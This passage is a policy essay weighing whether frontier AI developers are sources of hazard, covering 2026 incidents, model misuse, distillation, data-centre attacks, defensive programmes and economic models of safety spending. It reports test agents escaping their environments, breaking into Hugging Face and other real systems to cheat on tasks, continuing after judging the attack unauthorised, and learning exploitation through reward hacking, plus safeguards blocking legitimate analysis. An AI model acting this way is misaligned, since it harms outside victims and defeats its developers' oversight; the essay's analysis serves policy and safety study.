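Many security specialists see little new in these events. Horatau, a security engineer, calls the Hugging Face case "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". In his view, OpenAI took a model trained to find and exploit weaknesses, put it in a badly designed environment and told it to be persistent. Engineers have known for decades to expect such environments to fail and to limit the damage in advance. Channelwise's *Another day, another rogue AI attack* reports that Irregular similarly called the Meta incident a basic configuration error, not a sophisticated attack or an escape.

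Experts interviewed for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mostly agreed that the isolation was poor. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said that the agent had not "gone rogue", because it had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" fitted in one sense, because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task, even though the agent had no malicious goals of its own.

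OpenAI can still be called a source of hazard if Horatau is right and the break-in was not a hostile machine overpowering a careful company. A company that keeps a dangerous model in a weak enclosure endangers other people by its own activity, much like the owner of the chemical tank without a barrier in DHS's definition of an accidental hazard. Horatau's objection also implies that OpenAI could have prevented the harm at a modest cost, which strengthens one part of the case. Hugging Face could have closed the particular weaknesses that the models used, but it had no way to know what was happening in OpenAI's tests.

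The objection better supports the case for cooperative defence. Unlike the imaginary Fortress, OpenAI had far from perfect security. An experienced outsider reviewing its test environment might well have spotted the gap, and CISA offers free security reviews. A review that found the gap would have benefited the public, even though such reviews are designed to help targets.

The events of 27 June suggest a limit to that benefit. By then OpenAI's staff had received a warning and correctly identified its source, but they let the test continue. More information about attackers would not have changed that decision, because there were no attackers. A rule requiring the company to stop a test when a model got out might have changed it.

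Part of what happened was unusual, because most software left in the same environment would have stayed there. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI found its training may have encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their normal tools did not work, and some received rewards after doing so. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher quoted by Forlini, similarly said that graders that fail to notice cheating reward it, which makes it more likely to happen again. Better isolation would contain a model that had learned to behave this way, but would not remove the tendency.

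Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. It had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, so they mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the systems were real. The oldest kept attacking even after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. The second wrote that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be wrong, then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. The newest stopped, as did Google's model when it recognised that the companies were real.

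That is some reason to hope that better training will reduce the danger, though Anthropic warned against concluding much from three isolated incidents. The models that broke into Hugging Face were also new and highly capable. In some of their written reasoning, they described the attack as probably unauthorised, but they continued anyway.

### How much damage the accidents did

The known harm so far is modest. The intruders at Hugging Face took some private data and credentials but left no sign of tampering with the public models that other companies download. The Medicare agent retrieved files from a statistics portal, not patients' medical histories. None of the disclosed incidents appears to have injured anyone or stopped an essential service. On this record, it is hard to argue that developers' accidents have done as much damage as ordinary criminal hacking or already pose a danger on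 the scale of a major chemical leak.

The record is probably incomplete, however, because companies can only report accidents they have looked for. Two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed the intrusions, and OpenAI took months to find most of its published cases. Hobbhahn also thought OpenAI was lucky that its models broke into another AI company rather than disrupting ordinary people's lives. Hugging Face had its own AI tools for detecting intruders and enough skilled staff to respond, while a small hospital would have neither.

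Whether "to a large extent" is fair therefore depends heavily on what more capable models will do. When OpenAI announced its first six cases in September, the company itself said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

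Keeping the strongest models off the market would not remove the risk of accidents. OpenAI says the break-in at Hugging Face was carried out mainly by an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The agent that got into the Medicare portal was also internal.

### Misuse of released models

Mythos, a model that Anthropic launched in April 2026, is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. System owners can use such a model to find and fix flaws, but criminals can use it to find a way in. Anthropic spent weeks warning about what AI might do to security, then at first gave access to only around 40 organisations, as part of a defensive effort called Project Glasswing. eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow* lists public bodies, infrastructure providers and financial institutions among them.

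A developer that holds a model back from paying customers presumably thinks a wider release would be dangerous. It may also like the reputation of having a model too powerful to sell, so the limited launch is only weak evidence of the model's abilities. Anthropic's accidents are weak evidence too. A version called Mythos 5 was responsible for the malicious software that ran on 15 systems, but Anthropic says its models used basic techniques in all three incidents and found no complex flaws.

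OpenAI's accident is better evidence that models can do this outside a test. Its models found previously unknown flaws in real systems without access to the source code. They were only trying to cheat on a test, but a criminal with the same models and no safeguards could have used them to attack a bank.

Criminals have already begun to use AI for this purpose. In May 2026 Google's researchers reported with "high confidence" that hackers had apparently used an AI model both to find an unknown flaw and to write the code that exploited it (Quartz, 2026). Part of their evidence was that the code had an unusual number of explanatory comments, a very tidy layout and a severity score that the model seemed to have made up. Those clues are better evidence that a model wrote the code than that it found the flaw. The case shows that the danger is real, but not that Mythos has added to it, since Google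 did not name the model and said it did not believe it was Mythos or its own Gemini.

A natural objection is that somebody else chooses to do the harm. In a world without criminals, Mythos would be a very good tool for fixing software. This objection considerably weakens the premise, because a criminal who gets past good safeguards deserves most of the blame. Losses from misuse should therefore not simply be added to losses from accidents, because the two show different things about the company.

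But the developer still affects how much harm the criminal can do, because it decides how capable to make the model at hacking, who can use it and which requests it will refuse. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour seen in its three incidents. If so, releasing the same model without them would add a danger that the developer knew how to reduce. Safeguards can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face discovered when they blocked its analysis of the July attack, so a developer cannot simply make them as strict as possible.

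One company's caution also has a limited effect if its rivals catch up. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones anybody can download, will soon have hacking abilities comparable to those of its own models. If so, Anthropic's restraint with Mythos gave defenders time to repair their systems but could not permanently keep the ability from criminals. Misuse is then more a hazard of the whole industry's progress than of any one company, and a duty on a single developer would reduce it only a little.

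### Side effects on other systems

In November 2026 the United States had a run of serious computer failures. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) lists an hours-long nationwide halt to flights, days of trouble with Microsoft's email and meeting services, disruption at banks, a long outage at United Airlines and the failure of an internal network for classified information at the National Security Agency (NSA). A popular explanation soon emerged that AI models had found many software flaws, organisations had hurried to install patches, and some of the patches had brought down the systems they were meant to protect.

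That explanation comes from a Washington Sun report which, as quoted in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026), relied on three unnamed sources for what Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress. It is often presented simply as something banks and the NSA told Congress, which makes it sound like sworn testimony. Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026) kept the word "reportedly", while Tangermann's headline presented it as an admission by the banks and the NSA.

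Officials were less specific on the record. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told reporters on 17 November that he was 98 per cent certain the outages were not a cyberattack. He blamed new technology installed "on top of really old computer systems". His account is compatible with the story about patches but does not confirm it. An unnamed congressional official told the Sun that organisations were trying to install more patches at once than their systems could handle.

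Other reporting makes the mechanism plausible. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, found that technical staff were scrambling to fix flaws that AI had uncovered and that some patches were causing failures. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials said that pressure to repair flaws quickly can make outages more likely if staff are not careful. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expected the problem to last because businesses will struggle to upgrade ageing systems while AI keeps finding serious flaws in them.

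Hurried patches are a reasonable working explanation for what happened at the banks and the NSA, but the link to the grounded flights is weaker. Neither the banks nor the NSA runs the country's air traffic control, and Mullin's remark about old computers could apply to almost any failure of a large system. The evidence so far doesn't justify counting the aviation outage as harm caused by AI.

Even where the explanation is right, AI developers are several steps away from the damage. Somebody else wrote the faulty software years earlier, the software's maker issued the patch, and the bank decided to install it without enough testing. The bank rushed because it feared attackers would find the same flaws, so the outages are closer to a side effect of defending against misuse than to harm that a developer causes without anyone intending it.

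Developers can still affect that harm. A company whose model finds thousands of flaws can tell the software makers about the most dangerous ones first, give them time to test their patches, and delay the release of a model that would let criminals find the rest. Customers who cannot reach their money have no such influence. Their losses have to be weighed against the attacks that the patches prevented, but nobody knows how many there were.

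## Developers as targets and as defenders

In 2026, rivals copied AI developers' models on a large scale, and Iranian drones wrecked data centres belonging to Amazon, which rents computers to AI developers and thousands of other businesses. Developers also began spending large sums to help water utilities, banks and software makers find weaknesses in their systems. People who doubt that frontier AI developers are largely sources of hazard can point to these events. If the worst danger comes from thieves and hostile states, and developers are unusually good at defence, a government may gain more by helping developers than by policing them.

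### Stealing a model

Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copied the finished weights would avoid that cost and could run the model for about half a cent per 750 words. The American research organisation RAND used these figures in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to explain why it focused on weights rather than a developer's other secrets.

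RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 people from frontier AI companies and six national security officials. They collected ways to gain access to the weights, looked for real examples of each on any computer system, and asked the experts which attackers could carry them out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of the study, lists 38 methods. Irregular is a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded states, and the study proposes five levels of security against them.

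By then, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked. Sella Nevo, another co-author, told VentureBeat it was "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). He was about right, since by 2026 American intelligence officials were issuing warnings on the developers' behalf.

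The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because thefts can go undetected and companies may choose not to disclose them. Some developers have promised to secure their weights against criminal gangs and disloyal staff, while others have made no public promise. Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and less sophisticated state hacking. The company expected to need a higher standard to stop a state determined to steal a model.

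Governments can offer developers classified intelligence about attackers, which companies cannot buy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers lack this intelligence. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) asked senior figures in industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security. They put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, and better sharing of information and incidents second. The paper also recommends public investment in security measures that a company cannot justify commercially. Three of its authors work for Irregular, the contractor involved in the test accidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the paper discloses that the firm could profit from the recommendations. That is a reason for caution about the auditing services it proposes, but less so about classified intelligence,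 which Irregular does not sell.

The theft of a dangerous model could hurt other people more than its owner, as in the example of the imaginary company Sieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a thief has none of the reputational, legal or commercial reasons for care that restrain a developer. RAND gives two reasons for securing model weights, to protect the company's property and to protect the public, and money spent on a developer's security serves both.

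The developer is the target of model theft, but it also chose to build the dangerous model and decides how well to guard it.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

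OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee, according to Just Security, a publication on law and national security. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and called the copying the core of their development strategy. The agencies believed that political leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the copying but did not direct it (CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

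The advisory resembles ordinary cooperative defence. The agencies described the copiers' methods, such as spreading requests over many accounts and routing them through resellers, and called for more information sharing. Anthropic was already sharing technical clues with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. The water industry's information-sharing centre also circulated a summary to its members, although the advisory has little relevance to water utilities (WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026)).

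It is less clear how much the public gains when the government prevents this kind of copying. Anthropic argues that copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or attack computers. That is plausible, because a copier collects the answers it wants and has to build its own safeguards. But the copier could build them, and the copy starts out weaker than the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, warned in April that copying could also strip out guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The commercial loss is much easier to see, though CyberScoop points out that authors, artists and media companies are suing American developers for training models on their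 work without permission.

### Drones over the data centre

In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Six months later, Amazon announced it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain operation was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported permanent losses for customers in both countries.

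In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard then threatened a frontier developer's own site, releasing a video that promised "complete and utter annihilation" of OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States attacked civilian infrastructure in Iran (The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026)). The Emirates prepared air defences around the campus, which was still under construction, according to Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning*.

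The March strikes probably did more lasting damage to outsiders than all the test accidents developers have disclosed. They are strong evidence that the data centers AI runs on need protection, but weaker evidence that AI developers in particular do. Only a state can shoot down drones. But Amazon's cloud serves businesses of every kind, and those customers would have lost their data even if no AI model had ever run there. The threat to Stargate came from a dispute between governments that OpenAI could not settle.

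### Who gets the defensive tools

Another argument for treating developers as partners is that they help defend everyone else. Anthropic started the best-known effort, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 7 April. It gave access to its Mythos model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay, and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

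David Mussington, who ran infrastructure security at CISA until 2024, complained that the project "protects the protected" (HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, 2026). The launch partners already had some of the best security teams in the world. They did not include small water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives, regional hospitals or mid-sized manufacturers, whose operations hostile states would like to disrupt. They also did not include the federal agencies that usually help these operators, or any allied government's cyber agency.

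Anthropic partly addressed this objection in June, when *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care organisations. Dragos, which makes security software for industrial machinery, also joined. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A rural waterworks is unlikely to qualify on that basis, although it may benefit if its software supplier does. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such tools.

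In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a broader programme that security teams can apply to join. It also announced a plan to reach infrastructure operators through the companies that already protect them, such as Accenture, CrowdStrike, Deloitte and Rockwell Automation. Anthropic gives these companies its models, threat research and on-site engineers to help them repair their customers' systems. A utility that cannot afford such a contractor gets no direct help. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure* that Anthropic did not specify who would pay for the computing. Open-source projects can get free scans, but no human checks the reports before volunteers receive them.

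Anthropic has a separate fund of up to $15 million in credits for local governments, with a limit of $100,000 for smaller applicants (StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*). The full $15 million would cover 150 awards of that size.

OpenAI has been more generous to the operators on Mussington's list. Its Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, announced on 3 September, commits $1 billion to essential services around the world, with subsidised access to OpenAI's models for water systems, electricity providers and local governments (Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026)). But Mussington stresses that the most exposed operators lack dedicated security teams, and a discounted model is of limited use to a utility with nobody to run it. Another OpenAI project, Patch the Planet, aims to strengthen infrastructure and the open-source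 code that other software depends on, so an ordinary business would benefit only indirectly, through safer code.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks by hackers using AI. They asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, security companies to share intelligence, and governments to fund and coordinate defence. They also asked frontier developers to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, along with money, training and practical help. The signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*). None of the requests Axios lists would limit which models a developer builds or sells.

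### Partner or substitute for the state

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, wants the government to join these efforts. In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro argue that officials have concentrated on securing AI systems and neglected attacks that use AI against other targets. They propose that agencies and developers test models together in realistic attack scenarios, share early warnings of new attack methods, and keep common security standards up to date. They also want Congress to provide a one-time $500 million in matching credits for using frontier models to find and fix flaws.

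Some of this already works on a small scale. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic says this took far less time than a human expert would have needed. Neither the laboratory nor Anthropic could easily have done it alone, because the work required both the simulation and the model. The $500 million is harder to assess. Much of it would presumably go to developers for the use of their models, so the public would be paying them for protection that their own products had made more urgent.

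Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are more sceptical of the developers' role. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), they argue that cuts at CISA left a gap that AI companies filled by taking on work the government should lead. Developers have reasons to help, since it is good publicity and they depend on the same software as everyone else. But these reasons motivate them "only to a certain extent", because a company's incentive is to limit its own liability and embarrassment, whereas a government's job is to secure the country.

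Ji and Lohn also doubt that finding flaws is the hardest part. Somebody must make sure that each patch works and install it on fragile, understaffed systems that cannot stop running. A developer's model can write the patch, but a water utility would still need engineers to install it and a time when it could shut down its pumps. Ji and Lohn think governments should continue to gather intelligence from all sides, advise operators and help them recover from attacks, as they traditionally have.

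Ji and Lohn agree with Kertai and Castro that the government should be more active and that developers' help is welcome. The two pairs differ over who should lead and how far to trust the developers' motives. Ji and Lohn do not argue for tighter control of models. They think attempts to block access would work temporarily at best, because other companies will soon build and publish equally capable models. A critic who wants binding duties on developers can therefore use their point about incentives, but will have to answer their point about rivals.

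### Whether the remedy makes up for the danger

When a developer makes hacking easier and then helps people defend themselves, whether the help makes up for the harm depends partly on who gets it, whether they use it in time, and how easy hacking would have been without the developer.

Even after a model finds a flaw, criminals can find it too until someone repairs it. By 22 May, Anthropic and Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to a progress report by Anthropic (2026), also titled *Project Glasswing*. But in open-source projects, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers had asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

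In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a response to the report, the security specialist Schneier objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it without details. Maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days for repairs, and Anthropic withheld details because publishing them before a flaw is fixed helps attackers. Outside security firms had assessed most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model rated serious. About nine in ten were real, and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. These assessments resolve much of the doubt about the discoveries, but not about the repairs.

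Organisations that employ their own engineers did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. The remedy therefore works best for organisations that were already fairly well defended, which supports Mussington's complaint.

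Timing matters as much as the number of repairs. Anthropic's limited release gave defenders a head start, and in June the company expected many other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months. Mussington thought the head start was already shorter. He cited researchers who built software around a freely available, middling model and used it to find ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser. If attackers and defenders would have had such tools anyway, Anthropic added less to the danger than its critics suppose and deserves less credit for the remedy.

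Better evidence would come from comparing the 150 or so organisations that joined Glasswing in June with similar ones that had to wait. Researchers could count successful attacks, days of lost service and failures caused by hurried patches in each group. If members suffered less and the others suffered no more than before, the programme would be a real offset. If attacks moved to those left out, it would have protected some people but left others worse off. Nobody has published such a comparison. Incident reports, which CISA does not yet require, would supply some of the data.

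Even a favourable result would not settle whether developers need binding duties. A hospital saves far more people than its waste could harm, but it must still dispose of that waste safely. Similarly, a developer could make the world's software much safer on balance and still run careless tests that it could easily have made safe.

### What locks cannot do

*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July during a test. Keeping thieves out of OpenAI would not have prevented the break-in.

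RAND's study of model weights has similar stated limits. It excludes misuse through ordinary paid access, which doesn't require stealing the weights. RAND also notes that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

Some security work helps with both kinds of danger. A strict limit on what can leave a developer's network would slow a thief and might also hold back a model trying to get out. Gekker and colleagues recommend studying how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on, and setting detailed permissions for what AI agents may do. But this helps only if the company treats its own model as a possible intruder and is willing to stop a profitable project when the model behaves like one.

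## Why a source of hazard spends too little on safety

A developer that stops a dangerous test loses time and money, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. The third premise of the argument is that a company in this position will not do enough for safety voluntarily. Economists and lawyers have studied the same problem for decades in factories, power plants and computer networks.

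### How much a company chooses to spend

Suppose a company spends x million dollars on safety, and its chance of a serious accident is

p(x) = 0.10·e^(−x/20)

With no spending, the chance is 10 per cent. Each additional $14 million, approximately, halves it, so the first $14 million removes five percentage points of risk and the second removes only two and a half.

If an accident happens, the company loses L million dollars. Its expected total cost, in millions, is therefore

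x + p(x)·L

The company should spend another million on safety only if that saves at least a million in expected losses. The slope of p(x) is −p(x)/20, so another million removes about a twentieth of the remaining risk and saves the company p(x)·L/20. The company stops when that saving has fallen to exactly one million, which means p(x)·L/20 = 1. The risk it accepts is therefore

p* = 20/L

and the spending that produces this risk is 20·ln(L/200), where ln is the natural logarithm.

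Suppose an accident would cost the company $1 billion and hurt nobody else, so that L is 1,000. The company spends about $32 million and accepts a risk of 2 per cent. This is also the best choice for society, because the company bears the whole loss. Cutting the risk to 1 per cent would cost another $14 million and save only $10 million in expected losses.

Now suppose the same accident would also cost other people $19 billion. With $20 billion at stake, the best choice for society is to spend about $92 million and accept a risk of 0.1 per cent. But the company still loses only $1 billion in an accident, so it spends $32 million and accepts a risk of 2 per cent, which is 20 times the best level for society. Spending another $60 million would reduce other people's expected loss from $380 million to $19 million. The company doesn't spend it because its own expected loss would fall by only $19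 million.

Nobody in this example is malicious or badly informed. The managers know the risk exactly and choose what is best for their shareholders.

### What government help changes

Suppose the government gives the company free help that halves the starting risk, from 10 to 5 per cent. The starting risk does not appear in p* = 20/L, so the company still accepts a risk of 2 per cent. It now spends about $18 million to reach that level, $14 million less than before. The people it endangers are no safer.

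Better tools have a different effect. Suppose government researchers develop a way of testing models that makes each dollar twice as effective, so that the 20 in the formula becomes 10. The company then accepts a risk of 10/L, or 1 per cent. It still cuts its spending, from $32 million to about $23 million. If it had kept spending the original amount, the risk would have fallen to 0.4 per cent.

The table compares these cases, with money in millions of dollars.

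| Case | Safety spending | Risk | Expected loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company is harmed | 32 | 2% | 0 |
| Others would lose 19,000 | 32 | 2% | 380 |
| Others would lose 19,000, and help halves the starting risk | 18 | 2% | 380 |
| Others would lose 19,000, and help doubles the effect of each dollar | 23 | 1% | 190 |
| Others would lose 19,000, and the company does what is best for society without help | 92 | 0.1% | 19 |

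The exact offset in the third row depends on the formula. If the chance of an accident were 0.10/(1 + x/20) instead, the company would spend about $25 million and accept a risk of 4.5 per cent. If the starting risk were then halved, the company would cut its spending to about $12 million, and the risk would fall to 3.2 per cent. The public would get some of the benefit, but less than if the company had kept spending $25 million.

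A formula of this second type may suit AI better, at least for everyday failures such as a chatbot giving bad advice. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses one because machine learning research suggests that errors fall along a similar curve as developers add training data. Under some other formulas, in which enough spending removes the danger completely, help can even raise the final risk.

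Under any formula with steadily diminishing returns, a company that bears only part of the loss spends less than would be best for society, and it cuts its own spending when somebody else lowers its starting risk. Very generous help can still make the public safer. In the original example, the company spends nothing once its starting risk is 2 per cent or less, so it has no spending left to cut in response to further help. Help would also work if a rule required the company to keep spending $32 million, because halving the starting risk would then halve the final risk.

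### Insecure companies and polluters

The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the best-known model of this kind, for computer security, in 2002. In their model, a company weighs the cost of protection against the chance and cost of a breach. For the formulas they studied, the company should never spend more than about 37 per cent of the loss it would expect without protection. The company in the example spends just under that limit, $32 million against an expected loss of $100 million.

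In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with two colleagues, included losses to other people in their model. Counting these losses raises the level of spending that is best for society, but it gives the company no reason of its own to spend more. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extended both models and used legal cases to estimate how large these losses are and how far the law makes companies bear them.

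They also allowed for attackers who respond to better security by choosing another victim. Security differs from safety in one way here. A developer that keeps spies out may send them to a less secure rival, but keeping its own model inside a test environment does not make a rival's model more likely to escape.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) similarly warns that losses that fall on others may lead to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity by private companies.

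*Regulating Cyber-Security* (Sales, 2013) compares companies with poor security to polluters. A factory spends too little on filters because some of the harm from its smoke falls on people downwind, and a company spends too little on security because some of the harm from a break-in falls on others. In Sales's example, an attack would cost the company $1 million and other people $10 million. Society should be willing to pay up to $11 million to prevent it, but the company would pay no more than $1 million.

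Sales had power companies and other infrastructure operators in mind, which complicates the case against frontier AI developers. An attack on a power plant also harms hospital patients and factories that have no contract with the plant, so utilities impose external losses too and differ from AI developers on this point only in degree. Sales expected utilities to be among the firms that underinvest most in security, because their failures do enormous damage and their customers cannot switch to a competitor. He cited a finding that electric companies took an average of 331 days to install security patches on their control systems.

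Nobody has measured how large the difference is. The example assumes that outsiders would lose 19 times as much as the company, but the accidents that developers disclosed in 2026 did far less damage than that. The comparison with pollution fits those accidents unusually well. Sales had to defend it against the objection that cyberattacks, unlike smoke, are deliberate. He replied that attacks are also a by-product of useful activity, in this case connecting computers to the internet. When a model leaves its test environment and breaks into another company, no outside attacker is involved, so the developer resembles a polluter more closely than a hacked utility does.

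Even for ordinary security, there is little direct evidence that companies spend too little. Most of the scholars Sales surveyed believed companies underspend, but some thought they overspend, because security staff and vendors gain by exaggerating the danger. Some of the evidence for underspending came from surveys by a firm that sells security software.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

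The legal scholar Guido Calabresi helped found the economic study of accidents. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes an efficient set of rules as the one most likely to minimize the sum of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents. In the example, that sum is x + p(x)·L when L includes everybody's losses.

In practice, the people at risk cannot bargain with the company for more safety, because they are numerous and do not know in advance who will be hurt. Otherwise, they could pay for the extra $60 million of safety spending themselves and still be far better off, since it would reduce their expected losses by $361 million. Calabresi's answer, as Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain in a survey of accident law, was to hold liable whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, whether that was the person who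 caused the harm, the victim or a third party.

Sales found no single cheapest avoider when a foreign state attacks critical infrastructure, because companies and intelligence agencies each know things the other doesn't. During the Second World War, nobody expected factories to install their own anti-aircraft guns. Sales suggested that companies pay for basic security and that the government defend the most sensitive companies against the most capable attackers, for example by giving those companies intelligence.

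This supports cooperative defence when spies try to steal a developer's model, but not when the danger comes from the developer's own tests. Misuse by customers falls between these cases, because the police may know more about the criminals while the developer knows more about what its model can do.

Holding the cheapest avoider liable works only if that party can pay for the harm. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a company treats any liability above its assets as if it equalled its assets. An electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, and might spend too little on running it safely, because it could never lose more than $100 million.

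The same happens in the worked example if courts make the company liable for the full $20 billion but it has only $5 billion. The company then spends about $64 million and accepts a risk of 0.4 per cent, which is well below 2 per cent but still four times too high.

A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it was careless, gives poorer companies a stronger incentive to take care, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. If courts defined proper care as spending $92 million, the company in the example would comply as long as it had more than about $7.4 billion to lose. But courts would have to know how much care is proper, and they may not for a technology that changes every few months.

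A negligence rule also does little to stop a company from doing something too dangerous to be worthwhile. In an example from Schäfer and Schönenberger, an activity brings its owner a benefit of 100, proper care costs 80, and accidents still cause 30 of harm. The activity makes society worse off by 10, but a careful owner doesn't have to pay for the accidents and earns 20, so the owner continues. The same rule could lead an AI developer to train a dangerous model carefully when it would be better not to train it.

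Limited assets are probably a smaller problem for the largest developers than for small ones, but some disasters could cost more than any company could afford. Shavell (2005) examined laws that require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance before they take on dangerous work.

### Competition between developers

Suppose the company in the example now has rivals, so that every million dollars it spends on safety also delays its products and loses it a million dollars in business. Each million must then save two million in expected losses to be worth spending, so the company accepts a risk of 40/L, or 4 per cent, and spends only about $18 million. The risk has doubled, although the technology is no more dangerous and the managers care as much about accidents as before.

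For many developers, competitive pressure may matter more than the fear of lawsuits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that falling behind competitors is the most obvious threat to such a company's survival, because legal claims over a disaster are rarer and less certain. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well these work in the long run. A rule that binds every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of delaying for safety, since rivals would have to delay too. A national rule would do less, because companies in several countries build these models.

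*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which three AI companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A faster company is more likely to win the market, but a catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three. Each company therefore gains from its own speed while bearing only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the main scenario, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of a catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 per cent.

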